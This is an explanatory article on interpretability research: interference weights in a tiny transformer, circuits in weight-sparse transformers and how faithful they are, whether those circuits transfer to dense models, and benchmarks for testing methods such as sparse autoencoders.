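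Turner and colleagues call such connections virtual weights, because the model never stores them individually. To include the MLP, they trained a transcoder, which uses 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons to approximate what the MLP computes. They then calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

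They gave virtual weights two scores. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove it. A negative value means that the model predicts better without it. This is the more direct test, but it is expensive to calculate for most types of connection, so they also used a cheaper measure, effectiveness:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight changes the score of each possible next token, and the variance weights each token by p, its probability according to the model. E is the average over about 537 million tokens of text. If a weight raises the score of one token by 1 at some point in a text, and that token has a probability of 0.5, the term is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the token's probability is 0.001, the term is about 0.0005, or 250 times smaller. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it raises the score of a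 token that the rest of the model already makes very unlikely.

One such weight appears when the model spells out ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After "IN", the next token is "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a lower-case fragment that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions". Those most effective weights all lead to plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

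More generally, the size of a weight did not reliably indicate its effect. A feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these weights were ineffective or harmful, whereas the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were on fragments of Chinese characters and were helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights of all types, the most effective weights were helpful, and the best scored at least ten times higher than any harmful weight. The moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

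Removing the least effective 70% of the connections (virtual weights) raised the loss by only about 0.01, which corresponds to a 1% drop in the probability the model typically gives to the correct token. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, or a drop of about 7%. The model performed much worse when the researchers kept only 1% of the connections, roughly as many as it has parameters.

Interference was only one obstacle to reading the network. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Keeping 2.43% of the weights was enough to retain 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, and retaining 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the scores of individual weights, and removing many weights at once could have different effects. Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a sparse network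 that a person could read. They now suspect that researchers first need a better set of components in which to describe the model.

The "utions" example is the best evidence that interference weights occur outside synthetic data, because tokens are known features that nobody had to extract. Superposition alone may not explain how many harmful weights there are. The model trained on only about 98 million tokens and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of those weights.

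The crowding that causes interference is at least as severe in large models. The tiny transformer has about eight direct connections between tokens for every parameter that determines them. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, like Trinity Large, and a residual stream as wide as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would have about 14 per parameter. Interference weights are therefore likely in such a model, but this ratio isn't enough to determine what share of its connections would be harmful.

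Measuring that share would be much harder in a frontier model. The tiny transformer has no normalisation, so each of its virtual weights has a fixed strength. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, normalisation and the mixing of residual streams make that strength vary from token to token. In the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers had earlier found many virtual weights that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. The researchers suspected that these weights were interference but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues say that their two measures don't scale well to frontier models, except possibly for connections directly to the output scores. For other connections, they recommend developing substitutes that need less computation, such as statistics on how often two features are active together.

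## What do weight-sparse transformers show about ordinary dense ones?

The tiny transformer of Turner and colleagues was hard to read partly because so many of its connections were interference weights. A researcher can avoid these by training a model with few connections from the start, and the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this as the big advantage of weight sparsity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the residual stream vector). This discourages a model from spreading one concept over many channels.

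A circuit found in a weight-sparse transformer supports a conclusion about an ordinary dense one only if two independent conditions hold. The circuit must describe the sparse model correctly (faithfulness), and the sparse model must work like the dense model in the respect that matters (fidelity).

### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, on Python code written by larger language models. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix could keep only two of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it larger in absolute value than one of the weights in use. Training began with every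 weight available, and the researchers tightened the limit over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left.

The models also differ from ordinary transformers in ways unrelated to weight sparsity. Most have no position encoding. At most points inside a layer, only a quarter of the activations can be non-zero. A dense table adds a score for each possible next token based on the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

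The researchers wrote 20 small tasks to measure how readable the models were. Each task is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose the correct syntax for adding to a variable, which depends on whether the variable was earlier defined as a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node in such a circuit is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The search gives each node a switch and adjusts the switches to minimize

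task loss + c · (number of nodes switched on)

where c is the price of keeping a node. A node that is switched off doesn't output zero. Its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The switches are the same for every prompt and every position. The researchers normally looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means that it typically gives the right answer a probability of e^−0.15, or about 86%.

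Gao and colleagues found that circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. They matched the losses because a weaker model might have smaller circuits just from computing less. When they removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task became much worse. But a circuit that can reproduce a prediction is not always necessary for it. In the activation-sparse model of *Sparse Transformer* (2026), removing some small circuits that reproduced a prediction left much of that prediction's probability intact.

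Part of the 16-fold gap may come from counting edges. Even if a dense and a sparse model needed the same number of nodes, the dense one would have more edges. Two groups of 20 nodes have 400 edges between them if every weight is non-zero, but only about four if 1% of the weights are non-zero. Comparing node counts would favour the sparse models less.

Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider without adding non-zero weights improved both, since the same number of connections could then be arranged in more ways.

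### Closing quotes and counting brackets

A circuit's size is weak evidence of whether a person can understand it, so Gao and colleagues also worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest one has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it closes strings in two steps.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the token that opened the string and write to two residual channels. One channel is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so it indicates the type of quote.

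An attention head in a later layer then uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. Its query is constant, so at the end of the string it attends most to the token with the strongest key, which is the opening quote. Suppose the head gives this token 90% of its attention, and the second channel is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single one and 0 for every other token. The head writes 0.9 or −0.9, and the sign determines which mark the model uses to close the string.

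The researchers checked some of this on ordinary training text as well as on the task. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the increase from setting it to zero. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all of the text. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit, so the researchers think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

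The second circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. Three residual channels mark every open bracket. A head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it spreads its attention evenly and computes the average of this signal over all the tokens so far. If the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 otherwise, the average over ten tokens is 0.1 with one open bracket and 0.2 with two. The model treats this average as the nesting depth.

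A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes or no. It has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the real tokens' scores for attention. If the sink's score is 10 and a single token scores 6, the token gets 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2% of the attention. If the token scores 14, it gets 98%. The average from layer 2 sets the query, which raises or lowers the token's score, so the head writes almost nothing for a flat list and a strong signal for a nested one.

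A circuit that averages should make predictable mistakes. Suppose the model switches to two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two stray open brackets in a comment before a flat list could give 3 open brackets in 15 tokens, or 0.2, and the model would close the list twice. A nested list of 40 tokens with two open brackets would give 0.05, and the model would close it only once. Both attacks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them. They confirmed the second on the unpruned model and found that the failures tracked the strength of the channel that stores the average.

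This diagram is less complete than the one for quotes. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 59 attention channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. They also removed an attention layer that mostly amplified the depth signal, and rescaled the signal to compensate. They say such rescaling can hide superposition, though they found none here. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowledge of the task.

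### When a circuit misdescribes its own model

In early 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. On two of his three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. He measured circuit size in nodes, so counting edges can't explain the gap. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but when he tested whether they were faithful, he found four kinds of evidence that they often weren't.

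The most striking result involves a nonsense task. In the ordinary version of the task, the model has to continue a phrase like "when Mia fell asleep," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the nonsense word more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But there is no reason for the full model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so the search had assembled one from parts that do something else.

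Other circuits got the right answer differently from the full model. In the full model, one head attends from the end of the prompt to the name. The pruned circuit for pronouns has no queries or keys, so the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit works only because its remaining value channels are nearly inactive on everything except names. Its diagram therefore doesn't show that the full model's head attends to the name.

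Individual nodes could also behave differently in the pruned circuit and the full model. One node was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another detected questions after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

The fourth test used prompts such as "when Mia fell asleep, Peter called", where the correct pronoun is "her" because it has to match the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had two names of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only prompts with two names of the same gender, such as Mia and Lily, can separate the two rules. On these, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied mainly on the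 second name.

The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. These circuits implemented the wrong rule, although the full model used the right one, and neither their size nor their task loss revealed the error. Runs with the same settings also produced circuits that behaved in opposite ways on the new prompts.

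The pronoun task shows why faithfulness and fidelity need separate names. Suppose a dense model, like the sparse one, gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts. The sparse model would then have high fidelity to the dense model in that respect, but a circuit that follows the second name would still be an unfaithful account of the sparse model. A researcher who studied only the circuit would predict the wrong behaviour for both models.

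Part of the problem may be the normalisation step just before the model computes its output. Suppose the stream is (1, 10) and only the first number supports the right answer. Normalising the vector to length 1 reduces that number to about 0.1. If pruning changes the stream to (0.5, 0), normalisation raises the first number to 1. The support for the right answer is then half as large as in the original model before normalisation, but about ten times as large after it. When the researcher removed this effect by reusing the full model's scaling factors in the pruned one, the circuits became much larger. They also did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one, which he had not expected.

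His results count against the pruning method, but he says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. They also don't apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because he replaced the activations of removed nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used the average. He chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits. He later thought using the average (mean ablation) might have been more faithful, although the circuits would then need about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The 100 runs also shared one set of search settings, so an unlucky choice could have affected many of them.

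Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, it must be possible to swap any two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing, and to replace an irrelevant node's value with any it takes on other text, without hurting the model's performance. They argue that mean ablation is still a reasonable test, because pushing a model into an unusual state should harm its performance more often than help it. The nonsense circuit is a counterexample, at least for zero ablation, because the unusual state produced exactly the behaviour that the search was rewarded for.

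A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into learned components, proposed removing random selections of the nodes outside a circuit instead of all of them. A search that removes many nodes at once can select ones whose effects cancel. For example, three such nodes might change the score of the right answer by +3, −2 and −1. Removing all three changes nothing, so they look irrelevant. Removing random selections would expose them, because removing only the first lowers the score by 3. The same reasoning supports letting an adversary choose which nodes to remove. The adversary needs some restriction, such as having to use one selection for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise, it could make a faithful circuit fail the test by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

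The bracket circuit has better support than the pronoun circuits. It predicted two mistakes on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it, and the long-list mistake also occurred in the unpruned model. The replication's circuits failed at this kind of prediction. The researchers did not do a comparable check by hand for the other 17 tasks in the 16-fold average, so the average is weaker evidence than the bracket circuit about how the models work.

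### Simplifications that fail on new data

The pronoun circuits matched their model on the prompts used for pruning but diverged from it on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same pattern with quite different ways of simplifying a network.

In one experiment, two-layer transformers learned to close each bracket in a sequence with the right type. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models were nearly perfect even on arrangements that never appeared in training, and about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting.

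The researchers then simplified the attention head in the second layer, in one version by keeping only the few directions along which its keys and queries varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but on unfamiliar ones it made many mistakes that the original didn't. With eight, it still failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original closed correctly. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that mattered only in new cases.

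Another simplification, which let the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the original network. Researchers who study a stand-in can therefore miss an ability that the original has or credit it with one that it lacks, depending on how they made the stand-in.

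The pattern also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one head at a time changed their predictions more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gaps were largest when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, and for one head, which behaved like an induction head, agreement with the original model fell from 75% on Java to as low as 61% on other languages. Deeper nesting made no noticeable difference this time, perhaps because brackets in real code come with other clues. All of these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the effect in a large model or a complete circuit is unknown.

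Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying with more varied data would help in some cases. For the pronoun task, that would mean adding same-gender prompts to the pruning set. But researchers would have to think of the missing prompts beforehand, and they usually want an explanation in order to predict cases that nobody has tried. Cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to stand in for a model's MLP layers, have a similar weakness. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, they can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers.

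### Reading one weight at a time

If pruning is the weak point, researchers can try studying weights without it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could understand a single weight across the full range of a model's training text, without first choosing a task.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those places and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

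To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only at the positions the rule picks out. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight at the chosen positions brings the loss down to 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. They also tested the opposite rule, which restores the weight only at the other positions. If that recovers only 10%, the weight has little effect outside the positions the original rule picks out. They counted a weight as interpretable if its best rule recovered at least 75% of the effect, the opposite rule recovered at most 25%, and the best rule applied to no more than half of all positions.

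A rule can easily score well on the text it was based on, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also scored the rules on text that the language model had not seen. Besides OpenAI's model, they used a sparse and a dense model of the same design from the replication, and a small Pythia model. The percentages below are of non-zero weights in the MLP layers.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
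|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 abstract of this work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which come from the less demanding test in the third column. Requiring a rule to hold over ten samples cut the sparse rates by about half and almost eliminated the dense ones. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they share a design and training text. The sparse story model's rate is about six times higher than the dense one's.

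The absolute percentages depend on the procedure. Using a different language model to write the rules changed them by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The rules are also simple programs that check a few neighbouring tokens, so they can't easily express that the text is inside an open string or that a phrase refers to a person. Some weights with a clear purpose therefore probably failed the test.

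A weight that passes isn't fully explained either, because its rule describes when the weight matters but not what it computes. In OpenAI's model, for instance, one neuron responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules for numbers with one digit, two digits, three digits and so on. These rules are more detailed than the label "detects digits", but they don't explain what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

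The low rates for dense models also need careful interpretation, because a test of single weights will miss a mechanism that many weights carry out together, however orderly it is. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, and the sample from Pythia contained no weights with a large effect. The result shows that studying individual weights is a poor way to understand dense models, and that sparse models differ in this respect from the models they might stand in for.

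### Do dense models use the same circuits?

Sparse training penalizes a model for spreading information over many channels, and dense training does not. The small size of the quote circuit depends on that penalty, so by the dependence test it doesn't carry over to dense models. It would be wrong to conclude that a frontier model closes strings with two neurons and one attention head. A dense model could still use the same algorithm, first marking the opening quote and later looking it up, with each step distributed over many components. Gao and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that bear on this possibility.

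One example is the long-list attack. The researchers worked out from the sparse circuit that a long nested list should fool the model, then tried the attack on dense models of similar capability, which made the same mistake. The weakness is therefore not peculiar to sparse training, and the sparse circuit led the researchers to a fact about dense models that they might not have looked for otherwise.

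The attack doesn't show that the dense models average a bracket signal, because they could also fail if long nested lists are rare in their training text or if they lose track of distant brackets for some other reason. Putting stray open brackets in a comment would help to distinguish these explanations. If a dense model averages the signal, the extra brackets should make it more likely to close a short flat list twice, but we wouldn't expect this if it only lacked practice with long lists. Finding the averaging head in a dense model and ablating it would provide stronger evidence.

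The dense bracket models of Friedman and colleagues partly match OpenAI's sparse model. Their first layer also spreads its attention broadly to compute the nesting depth. Their second layer then uses the depth to find the latest unmatched bracket, whereas OpenAI's model compares the depth with a threshold. This may be because Friedman and colleagues use 20 types of bracket, so their models must identify which type to close, while OpenAI's model only has to choose between writing one bracket or two. The first half of the mechanism has therefore appeared in a dense network, but one with a hidden width of just 32 that was trained only on brackets.

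The second piece of evidence is that the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens are strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models that started from different random weights. Sparse training evidently doesn't give a model very different strengths and weaknesses. But much of this correlation comes from the text itself, since a closing bracket is easy for any competent model to predict and a newly invented variable name is hard. Sun and Toneva's hard-coded transformers gave nearly the same answers, though they used six different algorithms. Correlated losses are a weaker form of agreement than that, so they are even weaker evidence of shared mechanisms.

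The third comes from what Gao and colleagues call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, each with four layers. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one small network translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the other direction. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions in hybrid runs, where the text passes through one model up to some point and through the other from there on. The four attention layers and four MLPs allow 256 ways to mix the two models, but the researchers trained only on mixtures that switch once.

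The researchers could then edit the sparse model and apply the corresponding edit to the dense one. For the quote task, they chose a channel that records the type of quotation mark, calculated how it would change if a double quote were replaced with a single one, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second task, a colon should follow "while True" but not "return True". Changing the corresponding channel made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker, and the researchers describe it as consistent with a partial edit.

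This is the only one of the three tests that intervenes inside a dense model. It shows that a meaningful channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction the dense model uses, at least for quotation marks, but not that the components writing and reading that direction are arranged as they are in the sparse circuit. Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model to imitate this dense one, so the match isn't evidence that a sparse model trained by itself, like the one with the 12-node circuit, would agree with a dense model. They tested only two tasks, chose a node by hand for each, and call the results preliminary.

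The evidence makes it reasonable to look in dense models for mechanisms first seen in sparse ones. For the bracket circuit, a specific prediction came true, and for the quote circuit, a specific direction has the expected effect, but neither result establishes that a dense model has the whole circuit.

### What sparsity costs

A sparse model of frontier size could settle the question, but nobody is likely to build one. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap between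 sparse and dense models, but the researchers don't expect it to close.

The researchers also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The largest model in their main size comparison, measured this way, had 14.8 million. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses over 3,000 times as many parameters for each token. Circuits for more complex behaviour would also be much larger, and the researchers acknowledge that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

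Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to use the patterns in their circuits as a guide to what to look for in frontier models. This assumes that the same patterns recur in sparse and dense models of every size. They call that plausible, citing the correlation between token losses. Induction heads give some reason for encouragement because they recur across model sizes, but they matter less for few-shot learning in larger models. Researchers could therefore use a shared pattern to decide where to start looking, but its presence wouldn't show how much of the behaviour it explains.

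The other route is to explain less of the large model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusals. The sparse model would need to match the frontier model only on those inputs. The pronoun circuits show why this is risky. A sparse model fitted to a narrow set of prompts may follow a rule that fails on other prompts, and with deception, the unforeseen prompts matter most.

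Some researchers instead look for sparse structure in existing dense models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders extract. Dense models may therefore be easier to interpret than the 16-fold gap suggests, if one starts with whole neurons rather than single weights.

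*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense model's weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, and researchers can switch these units off one by one. At equal accuracy, the resulting circuits usually needed fewer connections than circuits from the comparison methods. Because the units come from the dense model's own weights, researchers don't have to argue that a separately trained model works the same way. But AB only approximates W, and the errors add up when many matrices are replaced at once. In GPT-2, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices and then had to retrain the remaining non-zero values. In the largest model they tested, with 27 billion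 parameters, they replaced one matrix at a time.

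## Can an interpretability method tested on a small model be trusted on a large one?

The decomposition of Yan and colleagues is a method, and trusting a method on a large model is different from trusting a finding. Applying the quotation-mark finding to a large model means claiming that it closes strings in the same way as the small one. Trusting the method that found the circuit requires only that it would describe the large model correctly, whatever mechanism that model uses, so the two models can work quite differently as long as they are alike in the respects that make the method succeed or fail.

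Researchers test interpretability methods on toy models because they can fix in advance which attention heads carry out a task, then compare a method's results with that list. If they use the same method on a frontier model and it picks out three heads, nobody has a true list to compare them with.

A good score on such a test doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a frontier model, which may pose difficulties that the toy model lacks. Papers introducing these tests therefore put more weight on failure. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a method that can't find the right circuit in its small networks won't give faithful results in the best language models. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes the same argument about synthetic data. The argument holds only if the toy model is at least as easy as the frontier model in every respect that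 matters to the method.

### Where the right answer comes from

A researcher can know the answer because someone wrote the mechanism as a program, training forced a network to adopt it, a random generator produced the data, or the network's design makes its units visible. The table gives an example of each. Tracr is a compiler that turns programs into transformers.

| Test | What researchers know | Main departures from a frontier model |
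|---|---|---|
| Tracr | The whole algorithm and where each step happens | Mostly zero weights and activations; no superposition; no training |
| InterpBench | Which heads and MLPs carry out each step | One small task per network; too few features for superposition |
| SynthSAEBench | The direction of every feature and when it is active | No network and no text; every feature is a direction by design |
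| Sparse Transformer | Which neurons are active and what each one adds to the stream | Five layers; only simple stories; far fewer active neurons |

### Compiled circuits and trained ones

Tracr translates programs written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute, into transformers. Gupta and colleagues consider the resulting networks too unrealistic for tuning interpretability methods. Most of the weights and activations are zero, there is no superposition, and the task uses only a small part of each network's capacity. Important components are easier to find when the other components do nothing. Tracr's developers tried compressing the residual stream to make the networks more realistic, but components that were entirely zero stayed that way.

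InterpBench contains 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to carry out known circuits. Of these, 85 carry out the algorithms of Tracr programs, with trained weights in place of the compiled ones. The other carries out a simplified version of the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary.

The training relies on interchange interventions, in which researchers run a network on one input but give one of its components the activation it would have on another. For example, suppose a program computes 3x + 2 and one component should compute 3x. On x = 1, the output is 5. If that component takes its value from x = 4 instead, the output should be 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. Training penalizes the new transformer whenever its output after a swap differs from the program's output after the same swap.

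These swaps don't affect components that have no counterpart in the program. Suppose two such spare components add x and subtract x. They cancel out, so the network still gives 5 normally and 14 after the swap, although both components influence its output. InterpBench's training therefore swaps the spare components too and penalizes any change in the output. If x is 1 and the component that adds it instead takes its value from an input where x is 4, the answer becomes 3 + 2 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5, and the penalty pushes the network to stop using that component. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without this penalty often had spare components that affected the output.

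InterpBench also compared its networks with ordinary ones trained on the same tasks. In the example it plotted, the two had similar weight distributions. It then ran an automatic circuit-finding method on the InterpBench, Tracr and ordinary networks and removed the components the method rejected. On the 11 tasks compared, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks after this removal tracked that of the ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of the Tracr networks did. This supports preferring InterpBench to Tracr, but the ordinary networks were just as small and also did only one task each.

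The known circuits may not be entirely correct either. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zero, a method called zero ablation that was not used in training, some components outside the circuits had an effect. They acknowledge this uncertainty but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

The way a test network is trained can also favour some interpretability methods over others. On InterpBench, ACDC, which removes connections and measures the effect, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn what to remove (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on a few tasks, including Tracr ones, had found no significant difference. InterpBench may have revealed a real advantage because it is more realistic. But its networks also have very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every check. Such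 small gradients would handicap a gradient-based method, and this problem may not apply to language models.

### Features from a random generator

The InterpBench networks have too few features to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most popular tool for finding features. An SAE approximates a model's activation vector x as a sum of directions from a long learned list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Only a few of the numbers zᵢ, called latents, are non-zero for any one input. Each direction dᵢ is a guess at one of the model's features. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding x accurately from few non-zero latents, but it can't reward the SAE for finding the correct features because nobody knows what they are.

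SynthSAEBench produces vectors by the same formula, but from directions that the researchers chose. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 features are active at once. The data are more realistic than those of the basic superposition model because the features range from very common to rare, some are correlated, and 10,880 form hierarchies. In a hierarchy, a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give their SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

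No SAE recovered the features perfectly. The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its closest feature, combining the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct the activation from shorter sections of its list of latents, scored about 0.88 out of 1. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was in the activations, but the SAEs didn't fully separate it out.

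Knowing the true features also let Chanin and Garriga-Alonso detect an error that would be hard to see in a language model, where they could have measured how well an SAE rebuilt the activations but not how well it matched the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, rebuilt the activations best but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs rebuilt the activations even better but matched the true features even less well.

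The synthetic results also agree with several earlier findings from language models. For instance, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents in both settings despite reconstructing activations poorly. This agreement is good evidence that the synthetic data capture something relevant. But the data are built on the assumption that every feature is a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say they don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go.

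Such settings can change which method does best. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct number of latents. When all features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number over a batch, closely matched 3 of the 3,200, though it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

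Matryoshka beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU in SynthSAEBench, but did no better than them on the data of Korznikov and colleagues. One reason may be that those data lack the hierarchies that the Matryoshka design suits. Another may be that their features are more crowded, since random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions but only 0.036 in 768. Nobody can say which data set better represents a frontier model without knowing that model's features.

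### A language model with visible neurons

In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), three of the same researchers tried to build a text model in which the correct answers are known. They trained a five-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations stay on for each token. The layer's output is therefore the sum of eight vectors, one per active neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. A method for finding the parts of this output should find those vectors.

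To test whether the neurons are interpretable, the researchers had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most. Using only the description, the language model then judged which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The language model was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss. For a dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one, it was right 66.7% of the time, so the extra width explains only a small part of the difference.

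The researchers then compared an SAE with a transcoder on the middle layer. The SAE received the layer's output and had to rebuild it. The transcoder received the layer's input and had to predict the output, which should be harder. To measure success, they used the cosine similarity between true and learned vectors:

cos(u, r) = (u · r) / (‖u‖ ‖r‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For u = (3, 4) and r = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

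The full measure finds the most similar learned vector for each true one and averages these similarities. Suppose the true vectors are (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the learned ones are (4, 3) and (0, 2). The best match for (3, 4) is (4, 3), at 0.96. The best match for (1, 0) is also (4, 3), at 0.80, so the average is 0.88. Because one learned vector can count twice, the measure can overstate how well the true vectors were recovered. SynthSAEBench instead requires each learned vector to match a different true one, which would lower the score here to 0.80.

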